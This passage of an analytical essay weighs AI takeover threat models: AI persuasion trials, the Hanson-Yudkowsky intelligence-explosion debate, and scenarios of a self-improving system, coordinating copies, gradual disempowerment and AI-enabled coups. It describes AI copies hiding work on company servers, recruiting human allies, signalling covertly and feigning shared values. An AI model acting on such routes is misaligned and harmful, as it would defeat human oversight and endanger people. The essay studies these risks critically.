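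This trial comes close to testing whether people differ too little from one another to tell us about machines. The human persuaders had fairly similar effects. Ordinary people moved opinion by 4.7 points, the winners of an online persuasion tournament by 7.2 and the elite debaters by 8.3. The unrestricted AI moved it by about 14, and none of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large. A study of human persuaders alone would have given little hint that such a large effect was possible. Writing quickly is much less impressive than Einstein's ability, but it could be just as useful to a machine trying to influence people.

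Changing what people do is a separate problem from changing what they think. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 people to do things such as signing a real petition. In their second experiment, talking to an AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. Instructing the AI to use facts worked best for changing attitudes and worst for getting signatures. They found no sign that the models and strategies that changed more minds also gained more signatures. The effect on actions was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, so the AI was mostly mobilising sympathisers, somewhat as Cortés did.

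The effects on opinion also faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers had also paid the participants to listen, whereas outside a survey an AI would first have to get people's attention.

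These trials measured small changes in the opinions of strangers and small donations of time or money. In Yudkowsky's game, the AI had to persuade one particular person to break an important rule. That is probably much harder than getting a signature, but a machine with access to thousands of employees might need to persuade only one of them.

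## Whether breakthroughs come from a few minds or from many

If only a few large insights separate ordinary machines from a superintelligence, one small project could find them and get far ahead of everyone else. That would be hard if progress instead takes thousands of small improvements from across the economy. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this on Overcoming Bias in late 2008, and MIRI later published their posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was their word for a sudden burst of self-improvement by an AI.

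### UberTool and Douglas Engelbart

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. It picks a set of tools useful for improving one another, keeps the improvements to itself, and stays out of sight until its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. By his count, no more than three bursts of mutual improvement in history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

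The closest real case Hanson knew was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse they had ever seen, along with video conferencing and hypertext. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that travelling forward in time to see modern software would have made much difference to Engelbart. Most tools, Hanson wrote, also need "thousands of small insights", which usually build up in a large community of builders and users.

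Hanson called a design "lumpy" if its quality depends on a few crucial choices. Suppose two companies each get any given design choice right half the time. If a single choice is worth 100 points, one company will end up 100 points ahead half the time. If there are a hundred choices worth one point each, the gap will be under 15 points about 95% of the time. The gap shrinks further when ideas leak and competitors copy whatever works. Hanson thought such copying was why farming and industry had spread more evenly than earlier innovations.

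Yudkowsky agreed that these factors mattered but added another, which he called "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output feeds back into its own abilities. Engelbart's tools helped his team but didn't change their brains, whereas an AI could redesign its own mind. Yudkowsky's main precedent was the human brain. It is very similar in design to a chimpanzee's, yet humans are far more powerful, so he inferred that "the upward slope must be really steep".

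Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what counts as evidence. Hanson trusted models of economic growth because thousands of specialists had tested them over decades. Yudkowsky replied that those specialists had experience only with human beings, and that their models left out what happens inside a mind. This is a fair objection to using the models for a new kind of mind. But his own alternative relied heavily on one event in evolution, which nobody can rerun.

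### The comic-book charge

Hanson returned to the subject in *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about a future economy of emulated human brains. He wrote that the local intelligence explosion "looks suspiciously like a super-villain comic book plot", in which a lone genius has a flash of insight and builds a genius AI that hides in a laboratory, invents super-weapons and takes over the world (quoted in Muehlhauser 2016, *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*). Hanson said that people who believe in this scenario often assume that a few key geniuses produce most basic research, and that they point to "familiar myths" about geniuses who revolutionised science or weapons.

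The scenario's resemblance to a comic book might explain why some people find it easy to believe, but it isn't evidence that the scenario is false. Hanson offered separate evidence in a list of fifteen objections, among them that the overall architecture of AI systems had mattered only modestly in sixty years of research, that most research progress does not come from a few geniuses, and that humans outdid other primates mainly by sharing culture. If he is right about culture, a small change in the brain could have had an enormous effect by making culture possible, so the gap between humans and chimpanzees wouldn't show that small brain changes usually have large effects.

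Hanson's list is extremely compressed. One reader complained that the works he cited did not support such strong assertions, and Muehlhauser agreed.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky had already given his most careful answer in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), which doesn't assume that a genius starts the explosion. He illustrated its main question, how quickly the gains from self-improvement shrink, with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. The important number was *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. If *k* is below one, the total that a single neutron can lead to, counting itself, has a limit:

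total = 1 ÷ (1 − *k*)

The total is 10 if *k* is 0.9 and 100 if *k* is 0.99. At one or above, there is no limit. Yudkowsky described three possible futures for AI in these terms:

| Return on each improvement | Yudkowsky's name | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| *k* below 1 | Intelligence fizzle | Gains run out, and even millions of von Neumanns achieve little more than one |
| *k* slightly above 1 | Intelligence combustion | AI gradually speeds up the growth of the whole economy |
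| *k* well above 1, with fast returns | Intelligence explosion | One system improves itself far beyond everyone else |

He attributed the middle view roughly to Hanson.

The speed of the returns matters as much as their size. In Fermi's reactor *k* was 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes, a rate this slow only because about 0.6% of them arrived late. If *k* had been 1.0006 without counting the late neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI that can improve itself by rewriting its code gets its returns quickly, while one that needs a new chip factory has to wait years. Yudkowsky acknowledged that slow physical equipment might act like the late neutrons and prevent an explosion, though he expected a fast thinker to find ways around it.

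The first of Yudkowsky's two main reasons for expecting high returns was evolution. In his example, the step from *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, to *Homo erectus* took about 3.2 million years, and the step from there to modern humans took 1.8 million. If each improvement to the brain had been much harder than the last, the second step should have taken far longer. This is suggestive, but it depends on judging how large each step was, and evolution may also have put more pressure on intelligence later on. Yudkowsky discussed both problems and still thought that steeply diminishing returns fitted the record badly.

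The second reason was that people work together inefficiently. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov played a game over the internet against a team of more than 50,000 people, who voted on their moves. The team played far better than its individual members could, but Kasparov won. Yudkowsky later added that Kasparov had been reading the team's forum, which weakens the example substantially. Yudkowsky also thought science had not sped up much between 1970 and 2010, although the number of scientists had grown enormously. People have to explain ideas in words, spend years in school and sleep at night. He suggested a "hero theory", that an organisation has room for only one to five important people and everyone else senses that the positions are taken, but he admitted that the idea was not overwhelmingly plausible.

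An AI running on many computers could avoid most of these problems by directly copying what it has learned. This is Yudkowsky's strongest argument because he can accept that discovery takes a lot of work by many minds and claim only that one project might be able to run them.

Yudkowsky used the example of von Neumann to argue that civilisation wastes most of its brainpower. Von Neumann's brain was not visibly much larger than average, so Yudkowsky reasoned that humanity as a whole should be able to achieve at least as much as seven billion von Neumanns in telepathic contact, which it clearly doesn't. But von Neumann also had excellent teachers and colleagues, and many important problems were ready to be solved. In Yudkowsky's own fizzle scenario, a rebuilt von Neumann does much less interesting work than the original because the easier discoveries have already been made.

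### Simultaneous discovery

Sociologists were studying whether science depends on a few people long before this debate. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both thought of natural selection. Ogburn and Thomas argued that once a culture has the necessary parts, somebody will probably put them together.

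Robert Merton, who helped found the sociology of science, went further in 1961. He and Elinor Barber had examined 264 such cases, of which 179 involved two discoverers, 51 involved three and 17 involved four. Merton thought that independent discovery was the normal pattern and that discoveries with only one discoverer needed explaining. He still found a place for genius, and saw a genius as someone who does what many others would eventually have done between them. In about 400 papers by the physicist Lord Kelvin, he found at least 32 discoveries that other people had also made. It had taken some thirty scientists, several of them great ones, to duplicate those 32.

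These lists are weaker evidence of inevitability than they look. The psychologist Dean Simonton pointed out that chance alone would produce a similar pattern. If a possible discovery has *m* finders on average in a given period, and they work independently, then:

chance of exactly *n* finders = *e*^(−*m*) × *m*^*n* ÷ *n*!

Merton's counts of double and triple discoveries give an *m* of about 0.85. At that value, 21% of possible discoveries would have two or more finders, 36% would have one and 43% would have none. So a long list of simultaneous discoveries can exist even if most discoveries have a single finder and many possible ones aren't made for years. The fit is only rough, since the formula predicts about 11 quadruple discoveries and Merton counted 17. The lists also leave out discoveries that nobody duplicated, and they may credit two people with the same discovery when they found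 rather different things.

Studies of scientists' deaths give more direct evidence that individuals matter. In 2010 the economist Pierre Azoulay and two colleagues found that after 112 eminent life scientists died in mid-career, their collaborators' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover. In 2019 Azoulay and others studied a larger group of such deaths and found that scientists who had not worked with the dead star published about 8% more in the star's field, including some unusually influential papers. An outstanding scientist can therefore help collaborators while discouraging outsiders, which slightly resembles Yudkowsky's hero theory.

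For the AI debate, the most important question is how soon a second discoverer follows the first. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876, yet Bell got the patent and most of the reward. If an AI project could turn a one-week lead into lasting control, a rival who was about to have the same idea would do little to prevent it.

### Collective learning

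Research on collective learning, the build-up of knowledge, tools and institutions across many people and generations, also favours Hanson. In *Innovation in the collective brain* (2016), the psychologist Michael Muthukrishna and the anthropologist Joseph Henrich attributed innovation to lucky accidents, new combinations of old ideas and small improvements. They argued that a society innovates faster if it has more people in contact with each other, and if those people copy each other accurately but differ enough to try different things.

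Muthukrishna, Henrich and colleagues had tested part of this in 2014. Over ten "generations", students learned to recreate a picture with image-editing software and passed on written advice to the next group. Some saw the work of one predecessor and others the work of five. By the end, the least skilled student with five models did better than the most skilled student with one. The task was small and had a known correct answer, so the experiment is better evidence about preserving and improving a skill than about making a great discovery.

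Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) illustrates the idea with two imaginary populations. Geniuses have a 10% chance of inventing something useful in a lifetime, and Butterflies have a 0.1% chance. Each Genius has one friend to learn from, and each Butterfly has ten. Anyone whose friend has the invention has a 50% chance of learning it. If *s* is the share of Geniuses who end up with the invention, then:

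*s* = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 × *s*, so *s* ≈ 0.18

By the same calculation, 99.9% of the Butterflies have the invention. They are a hundred times less inventive, but the invention spreads so well among them that this hardly matters.

This example is a good reason not to credit individual brains with everything people can do, as Grace also argued with her stone-age genius. But a company could run thousands of copies of an AI as inventive as the Geniuses and as well connected as the Butterflies. The copies could read each other's work immediately and reproduce it perfectly. Collective learning therefore explains both why one isolated machine might be weak and why a large group might be very strong. The group's main weakness would be a lack of variety, since copies of one model may all overlook the same idea.

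### A few brilliant programmers

The belief that a few insights could produce superintelligence shaped the plans of the Singularity Institute, which at first hoped to build it itself. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, collected some of the evidence in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022). In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology would arrive no later than 2010. He thought that people would almost certainly misuse it, so he wanted superintelligence to come first. In 2001 his team expected its AI to surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". The institute also announced a new programming language, Flare, and promised that it could solve problems no other language realistically could.

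By about 2005, Yudkowsky believed he had a theory of AI deep enough for a very small team to use. He wrote that a deeper theory would save time and require fewer people, but that "those few people will have to be brilliant". He knew people who had understood his earlier theory on first reading but still lacked the ability to work on the project. This belief in exceptional minds affected the institute's plans and whom it wanted to recruit. In the 2011 live debate with Hanson, he still imagined a small team that has some deep new insights, goes down to the basement and builds an AI that can reprogram itself. He used a borrowed phrase for this, "a brain in a box in a basement".

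Garfinkel calls these examples cherry-picked and says that a full survey would make Yudkowsky look better. Yudkowsky was about twenty when he made the nanotechnology forecast, and he tells readers on his website to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person. The later examples are harder to set aside, and they show that he repeatedly overestimated what a small group with a good theory could do. But they are weaker evidence about the danger of AI, because someone who is wrong about who will build a machine can still be right about what it will do.

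### How the predictions have fared

By late 2026 many of the two men's expectations could be compared with events:

| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does progress need huge computing power? | Yes, hardware is central | No, better algorithms matter most | Leading systems need enormous amounts |
| Who can build the best AI? | Many contributors across an economy | Possibly one small team | Large companies with many suppliers |
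| Does AI need human knowledge? | Yes, a great deal | Much less | Language models learn from vast amounts of human text |
| Will AI designs converge, so that projects can share improvements? | Yes | Probably not before an explosion | Most leading models use similar designs |
| Can one design handle many subjects? | Doubtful, since intelligence needs many specialised tools | Yes | One design handles text, code and images |
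| When will human-level AI arrive? | Probably a century or more away (in 2019) | Unknown | AI already does much expert work |

Hanson's predictions about how people would build AI were more accurate than Yudkowsky's. In 2011 Hanson wrote that AI succeeds when cheaper hardware lets researchers apply old methods more vigorously. The following year AlexNet, an image-recognition program, won a major competition by running a fairly old method, the neural network, on graphics chips. Yudkowsky expected AI to be "mostly about algorithms rather than lots of hardware", though he didn't rule out a project that used huge amounts of hardware from the beginning. In 2008 he had guessed that a desktop computer could run a mind as capable as a person's. He has since blamed AI's heavy use of computing on the limitations of researchers. That may be true, but it will be hard to test until somebody builds comparable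 AI with much less hardware.

The evidence on human knowledge is more mixed. In 2017 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero became the strongest Go player in the world without studying any human games, and Yudkowsky cited this as support for his view. Hanson replied that he had always expected narrow tools to need little human knowledge. Language models, which are far more general, are first trained on a large share of everything people have written. But developers now also train them on problems whose answers a computer can check, and in mathematics this has let them go beyond what they learned from human writing.

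Hanson did worse on generality and timing. He admired Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense by typing in millions of facts by hand. Yudkowsky thought it was hopeless, and language models have since overtaken it at almost everything. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in September 2019, Hanson said that the key to intelligence was having many tools that are not fully general. He also thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away. He reasoned that innovation rarely comes in large jumps. In every field, the most-cited papers receive a fairly small share of all citations, and even the best locomotives improved fairly smoothly from about 1800. But smooth progress can be fast, and its smoothness doesn't show how far away the goal is. Citations are also a poor measure of an idea's size, because scientists stop citing ideas that everyone knows.

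Neither man clearly won the argument about the number of insights, partly because they never agreed how to count them. Eight researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, and its main idea, which fits in a short paper, seems like the kind of insight Yudkowsky had in mind. But turning it into a useful product took years of work on data, chips and training methods. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has attributed the advance from GPT-3 to GPT-4 to many small improvements. Google's report on PaLM 2, another language model, lists more people for data than for architecture.

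The central disagreement between Yudkowsky and Hanson is also still open. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research, so each generation of models helps to build the next. Yudkowsky thought Hanson underrated this feedback. But so far no laboratory has used it to get far ahead of all the others, and waiting for training runs and new chips still delays the gains.

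Circumstances have also changed since 2013, when Yudkowsky listed conditions that would make a local explosion more likely. Two of them, a small number of leading projects and secrecy about their research, look more realistic now. A third, designs so different that projects can't use each other's improvements, looks less realistic. He thought very high returns could outweigh all of these. If the leader's abilities rose sharply late in the process, even a rival seven days behind might never catch up.

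### Large models as cultural technologies

Because AI models depend on human text, some social scientists reject the picture of AI as a single mind. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, compare large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. A market price summarises what thousands of buyers and sellers know, though none of them understands the whole economy. A language model similarly summarises what millions of people have written. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is indirectly using the work of thousands of earlier applicants and of the workers who rated the model's answers during training.

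This describes where the models' abilities came from much better than the story of a brain in a basement does. Farrell and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that large models are "fundamentally different from intelligent agents" and that scaling won't change this, though they allow that other kinds of artificial agent may be possible one day. They expected models to be least accurate in situations that were rare or absent in their training data, but the next year AI proved theorems that no mathematician had been able to prove. People also learn nearly everything they know from their culture and occasionally add something new, so a system's dependence on its culture doesn't show that it can't innovate or pursue goals.

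### Byrnes's case for a sudden breakthrough

In 2025, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, defended something close to the basement scenario. He accepts that language models came from large-scale engineering but doesn't think they will ever reach superintelligence. He expects a different kind of AI to reach it, based on a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that researchers haven't found yet.

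His evidence is the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he regards as a fairly uniform learning system of about 100 million similar units. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in the human genome, which has about three billion letters. At two bits each, that is roughly 750 megabytes, less than many computer games. People with the same brain design that evolved on the savannah later invented farming, science and rockets.

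Byrnes guesses that somebody could train such an AI to human level with about as much hardware as one gaming computer. He thinks that once the new approach was clearly promising, reaching superintelligence would take between zero and thirty person-years of research, and at most about two years, even if the AI didn't improve itself first. He compares the result to a million fast, telepathic copies of an enhanced von Neumann.

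The genome shows that a fairly short description of a learning system exists, but such a description may still be hard to find, since evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce it. The genome also leaves out what a person learns from others while growing up, and no isolated human brain has ever invented a rocket. Several newer designs for language models have roughly matched the transformer without clearly beating it, which may mean that a better design would help less than Byrnes expects, though he could reply that these designs are all variations on the wrong approach.

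Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely make sudden leaps that someone could have made years earlier, though he gives a few exceptions, such as Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases. He also cites the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem, to show that a million-dollar prize doesn't guarantee a quick solution. Many proofs took a lot of work to find but look elegant in hindsight, and he thinks the core of intelligence could be like that. But AI solved open problems in 2026, which makes it harder to accept his view that language models will remain a convenience for researchers, like a search engine. If language models can do original research, the large laboratories may find the simple core first.

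A simple idea would also be easy to copy, since one departing employee could take it with them. Thousands of small improvements are harder to steal because they are spread across a company's staff, software and equipment. Byrnes himself expects that tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superintelligence once the method was known. The first group would stay ahead only if it kept the method secret or acted before the others finished training.

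## Which threat models survive without these assumptions

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued mainly about a single system that pulls far ahead of everyone else, but people who worry about AI also have other dangers in mind. Grace and Young (2024), in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, listed ten lines of reasoning, some of which describe the same catastrophe in different terms. Five threat models cover most of the ground, and they differ in who or what causes the harm:

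1. One system improves itself and overpowers everyone.
2. Many copies of a capable system act together against people.
3. People gradually lose control as institutions come to rely on AI.
4. A small group of people uses AI to seize power.
5. AI agents misuse the access that people gave them.

The three-step test gives a different result for each threat model. In the table, "weaker form" means that the threat model needs only a more modest claim. For example, AI might only have to beat people at the abilities that matter, even if no single scale can rank all minds.

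| Threat model | One scale of intelligence | Discovery by thought alone | Ability brings power | A few large insights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One self-improving system | Weaker form | Needed | Needed | Weaker form |
| Many copies | Weaker form | Not needed | Weaker form | Not needed |
| Gradual loss of control | Not needed | Not needed | Weaker form | Not needed |
| Small group seizing power | Not needed | Not needed | Weaker form | Weaker form, on one route only |
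| Agents misusing access | Not needed | Not needed | Weaker form, for a catastrophe only | Not needed |

### One system that overpowers everyone

At its strongest, the oldest model has four premises:

1. An AI system becomes better than its developers at improving AI.
2. It gets far ahead of everyone who could stop it, including people with other AI systems.
3. It has goals that conflict with people's survival or freedom.
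4. It can find a way to overpower everyone and carry it out.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, defended a version of this in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They expect a large company such as OpenAI to build the machine, not a small team in a basement. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in The Argument, identifies three premises that they argue for at length: a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity if it wanted to, it would almost surely want something that destroys humanity as a side effect, and all existing plans to prevent this will fail. The review also identifies two premises that the book barely defends, namely that nobody can soon build a superintelligence without long-term goals and that waiting for more warning signs makes no sense.

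None of these five premises is about how the superintelligence comes about, so the book's conclusion doesn't strictly require an intelligence explosion. It doesn't require a single scale of intelligence either, as long as the AI is far better than people at planning, research and whatever else decides the outcome. The reviewer agrees that such a machine would kill everyone but expects current projects to produce AI that is superintelligent only in some respects. If the reviewer is right about current projects, the danger depends on what their AI is superintelligent at.

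This threat model needs one project to get far ahead. A few secret insights could make that happen, but so could AI that speeds up its own development, so the table lists only a weaker form of the assumption about insights. There is now some evidence on the second route. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, agrees with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year before.

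AI may not have caused all of this doubling in speed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, repeats a critic's point that Claude now "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI development tasks. If every task takes equally long, Amdahl's law implies that speeding up only these tasks could make development at most about 1.35 times as fast. The rest of the doubling would have to come from other sources, such as more computing power or AI's help with tasks that people lead. One doubling also doesn't show whether further improvements will bring smaller gains.

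The threat model depends more heavily on discovery by thought alone. In a story in the book, a superintelligence releases a virus that seems mild but causes hundreds of rare cancers, and people turn to the superintelligence for cures. To be confident that this would work, the superintelligence would have to predict a new virus's long-term effects on human bodies without trying it on anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares present this as only one possibility and argue that a much cleverer mind would find methods nobody has imagined. They may be right, but here they assume that thought is this powerful and give no further evidence for it.

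The reviewer is convinced by the claim that ability brings power, and compares a superintelligence to a parent. Small children try to deceive one parent about what the other said, without realising that parents can text each other. The comparison shows how easily a better planner can see through a plan. But parents also have money, physical strength and legal authority, whereas an AI would start out more like a brilliant prisoner with an average guard. Yudkowsky and Soares also note that a modern army would easily defeat one from the 1800s, but it would win because it had inherited better weapons, even if its soldiers were no cleverer.

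These two assumptions can partly replace each other. A system that attacked only through software could test its ideas in seconds, so it would rely less on discovery by thought alone. But it would have to control the physical world through other people's computers, so the argument would depend more on the assumption that ability brings power. Without either assumption, the system needs laboratories, money, helpers and time. It might still win, but people would have many more chances to notice it.

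The premise about goals has little to do with genius, though people dispute it too. Grace pointed out that a system could make good plans for Walmart's profits without trying to control everything that might affect them. She also noted that AI systems have learned what human faces look like without missing basic features such as noses, and might learn human values just as accurately. But a system can learn what people value without adopting those values, and Grace accepted that training might produce one that only pretends to share them.

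### Many copies of a capable system

Cegłowski had treated clever people's dependence on society as a reason to worry less about AI, but in its 2017 reply MIRI treated it as a reason for concern. MIRI suggested imagining "an Einstein per blade" (a blade is a thin computer that slots into a rack) rather than one colossal Einstein. One rack could then hold several villages of Einsteins. They could start with all of humanity's knowledge, share every new skill, and add another Einstein by copying some code.

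MIRI also estimated how much experience such a system could gain. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day, 250 days a year, for 20 years has about 100,000 appointments. Britain's National Health Service deals with about that many people every 3.6 hours, so a year of its data contains almost 50,000 years of one doctor's experience. Records leave out much of what a doctor notices, but the argument relies on the amount of data, so it would apply even to a system no cleverer than an ordinary doctor.

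Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post by Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, does without the Einsteins altogether. Its argument has four premises:

1. A developer trains an AI that can do roughly anything a person working remotely can do.
2. The computing power used to train it can also run an enormous number of copies.
3. The copies work together against people.
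4. They acquire property and computers that people can't easily shut down, and then enough resources to win.

The second premise is a matter of division:

copies running for a year = computing used in training ÷ computing one copy uses in a year

Suppose training an AI takes 10³⁰ calculations and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ a second, or about 3 × 10²¹ a year. The computing power used for training could then run roughly 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky estimated several hundred million, which is more than a hundred times the number of people in the US armed forces and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, or find ways to run on less computing power.

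This number depends heavily on how much computing each copy needs. Reasoning models work through many steps before answering, so they can use far more computing than a simple chatbot. If each copy needed a thousand times as much as in the example, there would be only 300,000 of them, fewer than the number of people who worked on Apollo. That would still be a formidable organisation, but it would not outnumber humanity.

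*Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether people would know how to manage hundreds of millions of new workers arriving within about a year, and whether many industries could use them. But it still considers a takeover plausible, even without such large numbers.

The entries in the table follow from Karnofsky's premises. His argument assumes that AI can match people at a long list of jobs, which is a weaker assumption than that all minds can be ranked on a scale. The AIs don't need to discover much by thought alone, since a large population of them could run experiments, hire people or use existing weapons. The argument doesn't require a few large insights either, because many small improvements could produce the same AI worker. It does assume that ability brings power, but only for a group that has acquired its own resources. Grace had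 written that an AI shouldn't be expected to achieve what a society does unless it is as large as a society, and Karnofsky describes a population of AIs that large.

The hardest premise to support is that the copies would work together against people. Karnofsky set aside the question of motive and asked readers to suppose that, "for some weird reason", people kept building AIs that did this. He argued that it wouldn't help then for many companies and governments to have their own AIs, because the AIs could side with each other. Grace described a more divided world, in which some systems direct traffic and others try to win an election for the Democrats. Copies of the same model could work for rival owners and have no common plan.

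The Argument mentions evidence that AI systems can communicate in ways people don't notice. In one case, a model passed on its preference for a particular animal to another model through what looked like a plain sequence of numbers. This is a reason to doubt that people could always detect coordination, but it falls far short of showing that AI systems would share a plan to seize power.

Karnofsky's answer to the objection that people could switch the AIs off also depends on other people. He expected AIs to recruit human allies who would rent servers for them, or to hide what they were doing on a company's own machines. They would mostly wait to attack until they had a real chance of winning, as rebels do before a revolution. This might work, but any human ally could report the plan.

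### Whether a "country of geniuses" still depends on genius

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, returned to the idea of genius in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), where he imagined "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Its population would be millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, working ten to a hundred times as fast as people. That essay was mostly about benefits such as curing diseases. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he treated the same country as a possible threat and asked what a national security adviser should make of its sudden appearance.

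Amodei dropped the assumption that thought alone can discover most things. He listed slow experiments, missing data and human institutions among the limits on what intelligence can do. He forecast extremely fast but not immediate progress in biology, with 50 to 100 years of advances in 5 to 10 years.

Part of Amodei's argument still relies on genius and on a version of the assumption about a few large insights. He argued that a small number of discoveries drive most progress in biology and that the same few researchers often make them. He took this as a sign that skill matters more than luck, and thought that a much larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

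Whether the multiplication matters depends on the task. If a job takes 100,000 hours of ordinary programming and divides neatly, 100,000 competent programmers can finish it in an hour, and none of them needs to be a genius. Now suppose that only one person in a million can prove a certain theorem. A random group of 100,000 people has about a 90% chance of containing nobody who can:

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^100,000 ≈ 0.90

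Copying one ordinary mathematician 100,000 times would be even worse, because every copy would have much the same limits. A country of competent professionals probably couldn't prove the theorem that a country of geniuses could.

Much of what a hostile population of AIs would do, such as searching software for flaws, running businesses and writing to millions of people, is like the programming job because it takes a lot of competent work. Inventing a decisive new weapon may be more like the theorem. The threat therefore largely survives if we replace the geniuses with competent professionals, as Karnofsky did. Amodei's forecast of rapid cures depends more on the AIs being geniuses, and AI's mathematical results in 2026 make it easier to believe that they could be.

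The word "country" needs as much scrutiny as "geniuses". A country has territory, an army, courts and a government that other governments recognise. The copies in a data centre have none of these, and they depend on someone else to pay for their electricity. A security adviser would be right to fear a new country of brilliant people, but partly because of powers that the copies would lack until people granted them or the copies took them. The comparison therefore assumes Karnofsky's fourth premise, which he needed a long appendix to defend.

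### Institutions that stop needing people

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a catastrophe without a sudden attack. Machine learning is good at achieving what people can measure, which is often different from what they want. For example, a police force may want less crime but measure success by the number of reported crimes. An AI used to lower this number might do so partly by discouraging people from reporting crimes. As AI makes more decisions, the gap between what is measured and what people want could widen until people no longer understand what is happening well enough to correct it.

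Jan Kulveit and five colleagues gave a more general argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025):

1. Companies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes, purchases and consent.
2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for much of what people contribute.
3. Competition pushes institutions to use the substitute.
4. Institutions that need people less also serve them less, and people gradually lose the means to reverse this.

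In this argument, a firm that refuses to replace its staff with AI may lose business to one that does. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to care whether its citizens are healthy and educated. The argument doesn't require a machine to rebel or anyone to intend the result.

The threat model in which people gradually hand over work and decisions to AI does not assume a single scale of intelligence, because AI can replace people one job at a time and remain bad at other jobs. It also does not depend on discovery by thought alone or on a few large insights, since slow, ordinary improvement is enough. It does assume a weaker link between ability and power, in that people hand over decisions because AI makes them well, or at least cheaply.

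Grace and Young compare people in this position to a child monarch such as Henry VI of England, who became king as a baby and held official power while adults made the decisions. They also give two reasons for doubt. People already own software that far surpasses them at many tasks, and it hasn't taken control of their lives. People also deal with companies that are more competent than any individual, and protect themselves by switching to a competitor when one proves untrustworthy, as they could with AI systems.

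Switching works well for someone choosing a bank, but less well if every bank has made the same change or if the institution is a government. Banks also have a reason to listen to customers because they want their money, and people who have lost their wages to AI would have less money to offer. Kulveit and his colleagues can therefore accept that competition protects people now and still doubt that it would later.

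Distrust may slow the process. Grace noted that employers can't be sure what an AI system values or how it will behave, so they may prefer a person with good tools even when the AI seems slightly better. This preference would weaken as the AI's advantage grew.

States that live on oil revenue provide some independent evidence. Several of them collect little tax from their citizens and give them little say in government. But Norway has a lot of oil and remains a democracy, probably in part because it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. The comparison supports the claim that governments respond less to people they don't need, but it doesn't show that existing democracies would decay. It is also a weak guide to an economy in which machines can replace almost everyone, including officials.

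### A coup that needs few helpers

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described a threat from people in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who seizes power today needs many helpers, such as soldiers and officials, and those helpers can refuse.
2. AI becomes able to do the helpers' work.
3. A few people control AI systems that will obey them.
4. Those people can then seize and keep power without broad support.

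"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways someone could use AI to seize power. A head of state might openly replace officials and soldiers with AI loyal to the leader. People who help build AI systems might secretly make the systems loyal to them, and the systems would seem normal until the coup. Or a small group might have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

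The first premise has good historical support. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to take over the government in Moscow, but an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building. The coup collapsed within three days. Machines that obeyed every order would have carried out the assault.

Patel's point that power comes mostly from getting many people to work with you counts against the idea that one clever machine could take over, but it also helps explain the danger of conspirators using AI to seize power. The more a ruler depends on human cooperation, the more he or she gains from a machine that can replace it. This threat still relies on a weaker form of the assumption that ability brings power, because the AI must be good enough to replace the human helpers. But the conspirators don't need to be exceptional people, since they may begin with an army, a company or public office.

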